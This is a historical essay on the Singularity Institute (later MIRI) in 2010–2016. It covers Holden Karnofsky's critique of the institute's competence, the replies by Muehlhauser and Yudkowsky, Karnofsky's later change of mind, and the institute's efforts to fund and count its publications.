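Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had to tell donors what he thought of the institute although he knew little about AI. He interviewed its staff in February 2011 and published a long critical essay in May 2012. His argument about the staff's competence hardly changed between the interview and the essay. Muehlhauser answered it point by point in July 2012.

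Karnofsky agreed with the institute on more points than most critics did. In 2011 he told its staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one, if it came first, would do astronomical good. But he doubted that their particular work would help. Because he did not trust his own intuitions about AI, he looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute, and the people he knew personally mostly disagreed with it in much the same way he did.

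### A test for outsiders

The institute was asking donors to believe that its staff had rare insight, unusual ability and good general judgement. Karnofsky reasoned that people with those qualities should be able to achieve something that others find impressive, meaning something that many have tried and few have managed. Such an achievement would be evidence of what the staff could do, and trying for one would test them against something besides their own intuitions. He gave this as the reason to seek a patent or a product, which he did not think was required to make AI safe.

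He found no patents or commercially viable inventions. The institute had some publications, but they were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned.

Karnofsky spoke mainly to Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme. Muehlhauser later complained that Murray had not represented the institute's positions well. The staff said they were already taking up the challenge by trying to publish in academic journals. Vassar also wanted to assemble recognised experts to sort out confusing subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that people can be skilled at making sense of the world. The staff said they had little to show so far because they had often changed direction, as when they abandoned the programming language Flare. Karnofsky found this understandable but said he would wait for the achievements themselves. That was reasonable, because an outsider can't tell from a thin record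 whether someone who keeps dropping projects is quick to notice mistakes or bad at choosing projects.

The institute's staff said they had no patents or products because they wanted Friendly AI to exist before unfriendly AI, and any general advance they released might help someone build the unfriendly kind. Karnofsky replied that people with unique insights into AGI should also be able to produce inventions in harmless areas, such as speech recognition and translation software. He said these would bring in money and prestige, and would be a very demanding test of those insights. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing the question.

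His examples were poor. Google and other large companies already had teams working on speech and translation, and a handful of people studying how a self-modifying AI could keep its goals had no obvious advantage over them. Translation also turned out not to be a separate, harmless area. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper on machine translation. But the institute's fear of helping the wrong people did not apply to everything it might have published. Ring and Orseau's paper on delusion boxes, for example, is of little use to anyone who wants to build an AGI.

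In May 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the same questions by phone. Tallinn thought humanity had at least a 10% chance of dying in an AGI disaster, and compared the situation to having a terminal disease. He said that asking the institute for commercial by-products was like requiring that the cure also be useful for something else. But Karnofsky had asked partly to get evidence about the team, and a dying patient also has good reason to ask whether the doctor has cured anything before. Tallinn also said that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the problems that mattered. He had technical knowledge, but he was a major donor and not an AI researcher.

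A LessWrong user quoted Karnofsky's summary of the exchange in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*. Karnofsky wrote that his disagreements with Tallinn had more to do with philosophy, and with intuitions about how people would behave, than with computer science. If so, the institute's philosophy papers were more relevant than he had allowed, and an endorsement from a computer scientist would have settled less than he hoped.

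### Betting on people

By 2012, GiveWell had begun to consider charities of every kind, and its followers kept asking about the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. He thought that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating. Beckstead, Kruel and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among those who commented on his draft. Muehlhauser, who also read it, told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had not answered in clear writing.

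GiveWell usually recommended charities that repeat activities with a record of success, so it could look at earlier results. Nobody had built a Friendly AI, so a donor to the institute was betting on its people. Karnofsky thought donors were likely to be too optimistic about such bets because they naturally compare a new organisation with ones whose achievements they know about, which tend to be the effective ones. He said he would be extremely wary of a group that seemed badly suited to its task, even if he fully accepted its mission and saw nobody else pursuing it.

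He also had three objections to the institute's theory. He thought an all-powerful AI designed to be Friendly would very probably still cause a catastrophe. He thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that works out options and displays them, as Google Maps does, instead of acting on them. And he thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

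### The missing replies

Karnofsky had read a very large share of what the institute had published, including most of the Sequences, and found no clear reply to any of these objections. He counted this against the staff's general competence, because one of their main goals was to raise awareness of AI risks and they could hardly do that well without clear arguments.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that people had proposed too many different solutions for the institute to address them all, so it had not been negligent in leaving out tool AI. Kurzweil thought the obvious solution was to merge humans with machines, Schmidhuber favoured AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they perceive, and Goertzel had a different idea. None of them saw tool AI as the obvious solution, and Russell and Norvig's textbook did not mention it when discussing the risks.

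An email from Tallinn supports him. According to the staff, Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. When Karnofsky described a program of roughly this kind in May 2011, Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered", so the idea was evidently not obvious. But a year later the institute still had no written answer to it.

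Yudkowsky's defence addresses one objection but not the pattern Karnofsky complained about. Muehlhauser (2012) mostly conceded that pattern in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and quoted Chris Hallquist, who had tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson and had "ended up with very little" even after guessing what belonged in the gaps. Muehlhauser blamed a shortage of money and of capable people willing to accept a nonprofit salary and give up the chance of a university career.

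A staff shortage only partly explains this. Muehlhauser estimated that the Sequences ran to more than a million words, so Yudkowsky had clearly found time to write. A short, orderly statement of the case for worrying about AI would have taken a small fraction of that effort, and donors like Karnofsky needed it more than another essay on reasoning.

Muehlhauser also thought the Sequences had raised more awareness than a set of clear academic papers normally would. He said the same of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing online. This is plausible for the general public, and the institute did find many recruits that way. But Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences and still could not say how the institute would answer him.

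Yudkowsky ended his reply by arguing that the world needs full-time specialists in Friendly AI, just as it needs specialists in pricing interest-rate options. Whichever design was safest, he said, someone would have to work out from the mathematics what the machine would do. This is a good argument for creating the job, but Karnofsky had asked whether the institute's staff were the right people to do it, and he could not judge that from the difficulty of the work.

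### Supporters who had not said they agreed

In 2012, Karnofsky still thought the institute should have won more impressive endorsements if it argued its enormous claims well. People had told him to look at Thiel and Kurzweil. He could find no public statement by either man agreeing with the institute's specific views, and after hearing them speak at the Summit, he suspected they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits badly with the belief that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think safety depends on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky guessed they might support the institute because they liked the Summit or wanted more interest in ambitious technology. He said clear statements from them in favour of Friendliness theory would change his view somewhat.

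Muehlhauser conceded that this criticism was generally true. He rightly thought the textbook's discussion of Yudkowsky was worth more than the celebrity endorsements on the institute's new donation page. He also said that, as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, but that this was changing.

If nobody asks for endorsements, their absence is weaker evidence about whether experts agree, but it is still evidence about the organisation. Karnofsky had told the staff in February 2011 that endorsements would affect his opinion, and they had agreed that they needed to prove themselves to outsiders. More than a year later, they apparently had not asked even Thiel, a major donor, for a public statement of the kind Karnofsky wanted.

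### Tests with a quick result

Karnofsky used "feedback loop" to mean repeatedly trying something, seeing how it goes and making small changes. A company that makes a bad product soon loses customers, but a charity can carry on for years without learning that it achieves nothing, because its donors are not the people it is meant to help. Karnofsky regarded this lack of feedback as one of the main obstacles to doing good through a nonprofit, and he liked charities that tried to overcome it.

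Karnofsky thought the institute had passed up chances to test itself. He considered its strategic plan and monthly reports improvements, but found their goals either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. A single extra paper would meet the latter goal, even if nobody read it. He also had the impression that the staff preferred to engage people naturally drawn to their ideas and gave low priority to those who disagreed.

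Muehlhauser replied that the institute had often thought about commercial products but that they would generally be large distractions from its work. He said the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a new group the institute was helping to set up to teach people to think better, was in a better position to sell something. He agreed that the institute should test itself wherever it could, but said this was hard for researchers who study the distant future, since they may have to wait thirty years to find out who was right.

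He then weakened the excuse he had offered by pointing out that the Future of Humanity Institute did the same kind of work and had more to show for it, including many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards for Bostrom. Bostrom could not see thirty years ahead either, but researchers can get feedback on their reasoning long before anyone can check their predictions. A referee can tell an author that a premise is false or that someone has already answered the argument.

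Earlier in his reply, Muehlhauser had argued that the Oxford institute and the Singularity Institute complemented each other. Oxford's name gave the subject credibility and helped produce papers, books and media appearances. The Singularity Institute was freer to do strange things, such as using Harry Potter fan fiction to attract young mathematicians, and he thought it was better placed to run a wiki on AI risk with dozens of part-time contributors. Bostrom had also said there was an advantage in having one group inside academia and one outside it, where it was easier to hire people with unusual backgrounds.

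This is a good reason for a donor to want both groups to exist, but it does not answer Karnofsky's criticism. Muehlhauser admitted that his institute lacked the "publishing productivity" of Bostrom's group at Oxford. The comparison supports Karnofsky's criticism, because it shows that a small group working on nearly the same problems could pass his test. Its Oxford affiliation surely helped, but Bostrom's group also wrote the papers and submitted them.

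### The claim to superior rationality

Karnofsky thought the institute and its supporters often talked as if they were unusually rational or had special insight into what rationality is. He saw little evidence for either. Supporters referred him to the Sequences, which he enjoyed and mostly agreed with, but he said someone can write a series of pleasant, sensible essays on what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. He thought the best evidence of superior rationality would be impressive success, such as a thriving company, a prestigious award, a clear innovation, or wealth and power. He cited Yudkowsky's warning to be careful about defining the rationalist as anyone but the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

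Karnofsky worried about the effect of this belief on the institute's work. He thought that when its arguments won little support, the institute too often decided that the people who rejected them were not rational enough, instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments. Vassar's reported view in 2010, that anyone put off by Yudkowsky's remarks was too irrational to be useful, is a clear example. Karnofsky also suspected that the staff hired and listened to people who already shared their assumptions.

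Muehlhauser answered that rationality predicts success only weakly, and only when other things are equal. He cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich and joked that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable route to success. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Karnofsky replied that rationality is a strong but imperfect predictor among people as privileged as most of the institute's supporters. Muehlhauser responded that the studies finding a weak link had looked at privileged Westerners, and wondered whether Karnofsky meant something different by "rationality".

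One reader pointed out that psychologists mostly test for well-known biases, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence a guess about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Hardly anyone's life goes badly because of that. The reader thought other kinds of irrationality do far more damage and Karnofsky was unusually good at avoiding them. If so, test scores could predict success weakly even if good judgement in the ordinary sense predicts it strongly.

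A lack of conspicuous success is weak evidence about one person's rationality but stronger evidence about a group's. Suppose a very rational person has a 20% chance of a conspicuous success within ten years, and an equally clever but less rational person has a 10% chance. If one person has no such success, the odds that they are the more rational kind fall by only about a ninth. If ten people have none, and their chances are independent, the odds that the group is the more rational kind fall to less than a third of what they were. The institute's staff worked together on the same few projects, so their chances were not independent and the real effect would be smaller. On these made-up numbers, Karnofsky's evidence is worth taking into account but far from decisive.

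Muehlhauser's own account of the institute is more damaging. In a comment under Karnofsky's essay, he listed what had changed since he joined the staff in September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, a working list of its donors, regular progress reports and a written list of the research problems it was studying. It was also improving its bookkeeping with its accountant's help. He said it was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". When he started as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

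Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened with the funding of earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed and said that many had cost very little. The list of research problems had taken him sixteen hours, and much of the rest was in a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He wrote that the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. Yudkowsky later explained that he had known he could not run an organisation. The people he had relied on to do it had not succeeded either, and donations had kept the institute going until it found Muehlhauser.

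Someone who had watched several other charities go through the same stage, including two attempts to set up Wikimedia UK, thought the institute was quite normal. New charities often take years to do things that look obvious afterwards. This is a fair defence against a charge of unusual incompetence, but it doesn't support a claim to unusual rationality. Karnofsky's complaint was that the institute had not shown itself to be better than normal.

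Poor management is harder to interpret as evidence about research. Yudkowsky wrote that managing a nonprofit and finding good mathematical problems are different skills, and that he had only claimed to have the second. He had a point, since many excellent mathematicians would make terrible executives. But another reader noticed a habit that could affect both management and research. The staff had run a charity for years without consulting the basic books on running one, and they might be making the same mistake when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Yudkowsky had done something similar in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which does not cite the philosophers who had already worked on its central idea.

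Karnofsky was also bothered that the institute had lost about 22% of its 2009 budget to theft and had not properly explained what happened. Muehlhauser replied that two former employees had taken the money, and that the institute had won court judgments requiring them to repay all of it and had recovered several thousand dollars so far. He said the institute now had fewer bank accounts, which at least three staff members checked regularly. His reply answers most of the complaint, which had little to do with whether the institute could do research.

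### Few papers, many other activities

The institute wanted to build a Friendly AI, or to develop theory that would help others build one, but Karnofsky saw that it spent most of its time on other things. It seemed to publish little for the size of its staff. The core staff appeared more interested in LessWrong and in training people to be rational, and Yudkowsky was writing books for a popular audience. None of this seemed likely to advance the theory or reach the people who would one day build AGI.

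He added that if the real aim was to make people more rational so that they would eventually support the cause, it was even more important to test whether the institute's own beliefs came from superior rationality, but he saw no sign of such tests.

Muehlhauser called this objection "pretty easy to answer". He said a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of clever, altruistic people large enough to include some exceptional mathematicians. The institute had lacked both until very recently, so it had concentrated on building a movement that could supply them. He also reported that more of its peer-reviewed work was due to appear in 2012 than in all previous years combined.

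The order makes sense, and MIRI (2013) records him giving the same account of the institute's history the following year. This account explains why the institute had no large research team better than it explains why its existing researchers published so little. Papers also help build a movement among academics. Muehlhauser had made this point a month earlier, when he named Beckstead and Matheny as people who had joined because of an article by Bostrom.

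Karnofsky replied under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that this defence made the institute harder for donors to evaluate. He described three missions it might have: assembling a team to build a Friendly AGI, developing a theory of Friendliness that other builders could use, or doing whatever would reduce the risks from AGI. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had answered several of his criticisms by assuming the third and broadest mission. Karnofsky argued that donors can hold a group with a narrow mission to specific results and compare it with rivals, but have much less to check when a group may do anything useful, so they need more confidence in its people. He thought that Muehlhauser's main examples of success, which were the Sequences, the fan fiction and the Summit, were enjoyable but not enough to justify that confidence.

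Wei Dai asked him what achievements would be enough, which was a good question because the institute would find it difficult to work towards a standard he had not stated. Dai also asked another good question: how likely a better organisation was to appear in the next five or ten years if the institute's donors held on to their money.

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky also disagreed about which organizations to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser thought that reducing existential risk was the most valuable thing many donors could do and that AI was the greatest such risk, so in his view the institute only had to compare well with other groups working on AI risk. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations. He rejected the argument that even a minuscule chance of saving the world justifies a donation, calling it "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's name for extracting money from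 someone by promising an enormous reward that will almost certainly never come. Muehlhauser didn't rely on that argument either, and said that the institute's chance of making a large difference was not tiny.

For donors who wanted to reduce existential risk, Karnofsky suggested a donor-advised fund, which lets people set money aside for charity and choose the recipient later. This addresses the claim that the institute was the only group of its kind, because donors who can wait do not have to pick the best organisation available today. Muehlhauser answered that reforming the institute would be easier than starting again, since it had already gathered money, attention and able people. The previous few months' reforms gave him some evidence for that, and Karnofsky had said he would not be surprised by further improvement under the new leadership.

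### What changed by 2016

GiveWell Labs, the project that had allowed Karnofsky to consider the institute, grew into Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that work on AI risk would be a major priority. Later that year, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had changed from a sceptic of funding such work to an advocate.

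He explained his reasons at length in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has a community of experts. Hardly any experts endorsed the institute, so he inferred that they knew of strong arguments against it and were not bothering to state them. He guessed that these arguments concerned the difference between tools and agents, because friends in technical fields often found that idea intuitive.

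After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues had no particular reasons for dismissing the risks, but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. He had skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) before publication and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

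He concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. As far as he knew, nobody had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and some of the staff at MIRI.

Silence from experts counts against an argument only if they would be more likely to stay silent about a bad argument than a good one. Suppose that experts who had studied the institute's case would say nothing 80% of the time if it was bad and 20% of the time if it was good. Their silence should then reduce the odds that the case is good to a quarter of what they were. But if the experts have never studied it, they will say nothing either way, and the odds should not change. Karnofsky had assumed that they had studied it, which was a natural assumption for an outsider and one that the institute's critics on LessWrong had often made too.

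Karnofsky's change of mind does not vindicate the way the institute had made its case. He thought Bostrom's message was very similar to what the institute had been saying for years without much success, but clearer and more careful. In 2012 he had asked for clear arguments and for agreement from people with relevant expertise. He became convinced after Bostrom published a clear book and a leading AI researcher agreed with part of it.

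Karnofsky also revised his opinion of successful people. He had once thought he should try to become more like people with obvious accomplishments and less like those around the institute, who talked the way he did but seemed to achieve little. By 2016 he thought that accomplished people were often too busy to think carefully about subjects outside their work, or had developed habits of thought suited only to that work. A successful machine learning researcher had not necessarily reflected on the long-term risks of AI, and someone who had thought hard about them for years might be a better guide, even without an impressive career. He singled out Shulman as broadly knowledgeable and properly critical of what he read.

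This is a large concession, since Karnofsky had judged the staff by their recognised achievements in 2011. It is most persuasive on whether a danger exists, a question that a thoughtful person can investigate by reading and arguing. Solving a mathematical problem takes a more specific ability, and Karnofsky's reasons for demanding some proof of that ability still apply. He also said that MIRI had improved considerably since 2012 and had dealt with some of his criticisms, particularly its apparent lack of focus.

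Karnofsky had also become less strict about feedback, and now saw reasonable hope for projects whose work could not be tested quickly. In reading history, he had found many people who seemed to have been right mainly because they reasoned well. Jeremy Bentham, for example, argued from simple principles for equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexuality long before most people accepted either. Karnofsky acknowledged that people who turn out to be right are more likely to be remembered, but he thought there were too many such cases for luck to explain them all.

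By then Karnofsky also shared a house with Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had close ties to the community around MIRI. Karnofsky thought his social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind, which he attributed mostly to new evidence. He did not believe that he had made an obvious logical error in 2012 or had simply wanted to avoid low-status company. But he accepted that other people had learned more than he had with similar effort and had been rational to disagree with him.

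He kept much of his old position. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seems logical and has no obvious flaw, and he wanted people to investigate such ideas thoroughly before acting on them. He still considered feedback very powerful, and thought that much of the community, including the people who had impressed him most, undervalued it.

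## Paying for papers, 2010 to 2012

During the argument over Yudkowsky's standing in August 2010, one commenter suggested that donors judge the institute by whether it finished the papers it had recently raised money for. It had raised the money the previous winter in a drive called the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge. From August 2011 the institute tried other ways to increase its output, recruiting unpaid associates, hiring researchers by the hour and commissioning an article from an academic philosopher. These later efforts went better than the first, though how much better depends on which papers one counts.

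### A drive for named papers

A group of donors promised to match every gift made before 28 February 2010, up to $100,000. Contributors could leave their money in the general fund, which paid for the staff, the Summit and the Visiting Fellows, or earmark it for one of several grant proposals, many of them for academic papers. The institute reached its goal and, in *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!*, invited donors to discuss targeted gifts for future projects.

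Few donors had wanted to direct their gifts to a specific purpose. In the final tally, $78,455 went to the general fund and a little over a fifth of the total went to everything else. Comments on LessWrong give some idea why. One reader did give $500 to a paper on "hard takeoff", hoping that more AI researchers would take the possibility seriously. Another considered funding a paper on how many lives a dollar could save through Friendly AI, but decided that the institute was a better judge of where to put the money. A third earmarked €35 for a paper on collective action problems, while expecting the gift to end up in the general fund. When that paper missed its funding target, someone remarked that the cause was a collective action problem, since everyone would gain if the paper was funded but each person did better by letting others pay.

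Shulman later confirmed that donors had specifically funded only two papers, and said that most people weren't interested in paying for particular projects. Their reluctance makes sense, because a small donor can't easily tell which of two unwritten papers is worth more, and an organisation with a large general fund can offset an earmark by moving its other money. But as a result, hardly any donor had a particular paper to ask about afterwards.

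### Sixteen months later

Someone did ask in June 2011, and Shulman went through the projects one by one.

| Project | State in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| Containing a superintelligence | A conference accepted a paper, then the organisers cancelled the conference. Shulman believed the editors of a Springer book had also accepted a chapter by Daniel Dewey |
| Whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and AGI | Late. Shulman and Anders Sandberg had given talks and submitted an article to the journal symposium on Chalmers |
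| Collective action problems and AI risk | Submitted as a chapter for the same Springer book |
| Philanthropy and AI risk | An outside author never delivered, and a second author had not finished |
| Coherence of human goals | A paper at the AGI-10 conference |
| Software minds and economic growth | A paper at the 2010 computing and philosophy conference, not yet a journal article |
| Two papers for a special issue of *Minds and Machines*, funded before the drive | In limbo, because the journal cancelled the issue |

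The institute had also spent the grants for visitors and put a version of a promised FAQ online.

Shulman blamed a "substantial planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. The staff had expected to find skilled people to write the papers easily, through the Visiting Fellows programme and by other means. He added that the planned system for reporting progress had failed badly. The mistake was awkward for an institute that taught people to avoid such biases, since Yudkowsky had written about the planning fallacy in the Sequences.

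Two of the setbacks, a conference and a journal issue that fell through, were bad luck that the staff could not have foreseen. Writing for a special issue is a risk, though, because if the issue is cancelled, an article tailored to it may not suit another journal. The cancelled issue belonged to one of the specialist journals that Muehlhauser was recommending to the institute that year.

Sixteen months is a short time to publish a journal article, so the lack of any by June 2011 means little. MIRI's publication list for the next few years is better evidence, and it has no journal article or book chapter that clearly came from these projects. It includes no chapter by Dewey in the Springer book, and Shulman's article in the Chalmers symposium was a different one, written with Bostrom. The closest match is a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on races between AI teams, which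 is about a collective action problem and appeared in a journal in 2015.

The institute therefore did poorly by the commenter's test. It had met its fundraising goal in full, but the papers were still late or missing, which suggests that it needed people who could write them more than it needed money. The paper on software minds also suggests this, since it received no earmarked gifts but progressed further than most of the others.

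### Associates and researchers by the hour

In the Singularity Institute's August 2011 plan, Vassar's team made public-facing research its first priority. They expected papers to make the institute more credible, which would help it raise money and work with talented researchers. They did not say how many papers they wanted. With donations at their existing level, they planned to add four to eight research associates, and Yudkowsky would finish his books and return to Friendly AI. If donations rose by $500,000, they also planned to hire two full-time researchers, offer large prizes, host professors on sabbatical and run a summer programme for young people who had excelled in mathematics or computing contests.

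The associates drew no salary, but the institute paid for their travel to conferences where they presented relevant work. A commenter on *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program* (2011) described the scheme as a way to support more research with "almost no increase in our funding levels". Three associates joined in that round, and by July 2012 Muehlhauser had added about half a dozen. They included Vladimir Slepnev, who worked on decision theory.

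Another reader of the announcement used the institute's record to argue against secrecy. The reader argued that if Friendly AI was too hard for the staff to solve alone before someone built an unfriendly machine, hiding their work from possible helpers did more harm than good. The reader thought the institute's apparent productivity over ten years suggested that the problem was too hard for them.

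The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* announced four more associates and described their training. Bill Hibbard had a doctorate in computer science and was an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Mihály Barasz had a master's degree in mathematics from Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest and worked at Google. Marcello Herreshoff, whom Yudkowsky had mentioned in the meteorite video, had a mathematics degree from Stanford and two honourable mentions in the Putnam competition. Benja Fallenstein was a mathematics student in Vienna. Only Hibbard had a doctorate, the usual qualification for research, but the other three had good training for the mathematical work the institute was about to take up. Herreshoff had helped the institute on and off since 2007, so making him an associate did not add a new researcher.

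Muehlhauser offered remote researchers $14 an hour to start, and more if their work was good. Anyone who could work from home for at least 20 hours a week could apply. The advertisement read, "Age and credentials are irrelevant; only the product matters". As a test, applicants reviewed the research on how people change their habits, citing sources and criticizing badly designed studies. Muehlhauser thought the length of this test had put off many capable people, and he later replaced it with a shorter one. There were about a dozen remote researchers by the time of MIRI's July 2012 newsletter.

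When the job is to summarise a literature, a sample of someone's work is a fair substitute for a degree, because an employer can check the summary against the sources. A sample is less useful for original theory, which the employer may not be able to judge, but the institute mostly did not hire these people for theory. The subjects were mainly psychology, AI and forecasting, and the question about habits came from its classes on rationality. Muehlhauser promised applicants that their work would not fall into the "journal abyss", so the institute was only partly trying to buy refereed papers with this money.

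Kaj Sotala, who worked full-time as a remote researcher before the institute made him a research fellow in late 2012, published two journal articles that year on minds that run as software. He and Armstrong also wrote a conference paper on predictions of when AI will arrive, using a database of 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the institute. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI. Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters had placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were writing in the 1950s or the 2000s, and that experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. According to a note later added to the newsletter, the findings rest on an error in the dataset. The paper had passed peer review, but referees for a conference volume seldom check every entry in a paper's data.

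### The AGI conferences

For its more technical work, the institute turned to the annual AGI conferences, which published refereed proceedings. At AGI-11, Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise reward would not reliably do what people want, and proposed one that learns what to value. Ring and Orseau presented their proofs about delusion boxes at the same meeting, and Yudkowsky argued that a future worth having depends on machines with values as complex as ours. His paper was his first at an AI conference in the institute's list, and came eleven years after he helped found the institute.

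For AGI-12, held in Oxford, the institute offered $1,000 for the best paper on how to design safe AGI or give it safe goals, judged by its own people. Hibbard won. Yudkowsky had criticised one of Hibbard's earlier proposals in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, so the jury was at least willing to reward someone who had disagreed with the founder. The prize was a cheap way to find a qualified ally. But the institute announced Hibbard's prize and his appointment as an associate in the same newsletter, and then counted both of his AGI-12 papers, which he had submitted as an outsider, among its associates' publications for 2012.

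### Twenty thousand dollars for one article

Muehlhauser also tried paying someone with strong academic credentials to write an article. In *Funding Good Research* (2012) he wrote that the institute had granted $20,000 to the philosopher Rachael Briggs for an introductory paper on timeless decision theory. *The Philosopher's Annual* had twice chosen an article by Briggs on decision theory as one of the ten best philosophy papers of the year. The institute would comment on outlines and drafts, and the finished paper had to appear in one of ten named journals, including *Noûs* and *The Philosophical Review*. He suggested that similar grants could pay for papers on moral uncertainty, on whether advanced AI systems would come to behave like the rational agents in economics textbooks, and on learning people's preferences from their inconsistent behaviour. The post was part of a series, *How to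 Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012), in which he put prices on things donors could fund.

Readers disagreed about the $20,000 price. One calculated that it would buy about twelve days of his time at his consultancy's rates. Another compared it with grants from the American Educational Research Association, which paid up to $20,000 for a year's project and required only an article good enough to submit. A third thought it was a lot for a journal article, but worthwhile if the aim was to reach philosophers, who would give more attention to one paper by Briggs than to dozens by other people. A defender of the grant said the paper would take many months because the author had to condense about 200 pages of material into 20 or 30.

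At the starting rate, $20,000 would have bought over 1,400 hours of a remote researcher's time. Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which also took donations, estimated that a postdoctoral researcher cost about $200,000 for two years, including travel. If that researcher wrote five papers in that time, each would cost $40,000. The grant to Briggs was therefore not extravagant if it produced a published article.

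That condition worried one reader, because an author can't promise that referees will accept a paper. If each journal on the list had a 20% chance of accepting it, five attempts would give about a 67% chance of success, but at six months per attempt they would take two and a half years. Someone else replied that a respected name and a university post would help the paper get in, and were possibly the most valuable things the institute was paying for. This defence is rather cynical, and the name would not help where referees don't know who the author is. The better reason to hire Briggs was that an expert in decision theory would know which objections a paper had to answer.

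Another reader asked what would happen if Briggs decided that the theory didn't work. The answer was that this would be the best possible use of the money, since it would save the institute from building on a mistake. That was a good reason to pay for outside work even if it won the institute no prestige. A successful article would have shown that an expert could defend Yudkowsky's theory, but not that the institute's own staff could do academic research, which critics also doubted.

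One reader suggested instead advertising a prize to philosophers, economists, statisticians and computer scientists, so that the institute would not have to guess who was best suited. The reader also proposed spending $10,000 on a grant and $10,000 on a prize and comparing the results, which would have been a cheap experiment of the kind Karnofsky had asked for.

MIRI's publication list contains no article by Briggs. The introduction to timeless decision theory on the list is a 2013 working paper by Alex Altair, a research fellow, which MIRI published on its own website.

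Another LessWrong writer tried to estimate what a good paper is worth. Let A be the probability that someone creates an AI, R the fraction of researchers who would take safety seriously if there were a hundred good papers in the right journals, and C the cost of one paper. The reduction in existential risk per dollar is then A × R ÷ (100 × C). If A is 50%, R is 10% and C is $20,000, each paper lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which would be very good value. But the formula holds only if persuading a tenth of researchers removes a tenth of the danger, and if money can reliably produce papers good enough to persuade them. A sceptical reader promised the institute $10 for every peer-reviewed journal paper on AI safety, and doubted that the offer would cost anything in the next fifty years.

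### Was 2012 better than all earlier years combined?

The sceptic would soon have owed money. In July 2012, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the year's peer-reviewed work would exceed that of all previous years combined. He was relying on lists he had published, which had five papers for 2000 to 2011 and eight for 2012.

The table counts the papers in MIRI's own list by the year given there and the place where each first appeared, so two reports from 2013 that later appeared in journals count as reports.

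| Venue | 2001–2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Edited books | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AGI conference proceedings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other conferences | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| arXiv | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Website of MIRI or the Oxford institute | 7 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| **Total** | **20** | **3** | **8** | **22** |

The five earlier papers Muehlhauser counted are the three book chapters and the two from AGI-11. He left out nine papers from computing and philosophy conferences, whose organisers mostly chose them based on an extended abstract. This strict standard made the institute's first decade look worse and 2012 look better by comparison. If those nine count as peer-reviewed, there were fourteen such papers before 2012, and the claim is clearly false.

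Muehlhauser's count of eight papers for 2012 was partly a forecast. Four of them came out that year. Three chapters for the Springer book slipped to 2013, and a handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky slipped to 2014. He later added an update blaming "the endless delays of the academic publishing world" and listing the papers that had actually appeared. The new list also had eight, because one paper by Armstrong and Sotala, two by Hibbard and another by Dewey replaced the four late ones.

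On this final list the claim is true by eight papers to five, or six to five without Hibbard's. MIRI's publication list omits Dewey's second paper and dates an article in the journal *Topoi* to 2013, which makes the count six to five with Hibbard's papers and four to five without them. If only staff papers count, Muehlhauser's own figures give a tie at four each, and one side of the tie includes the three papers by Sotala, whom the institute made a research fellow only late that year.

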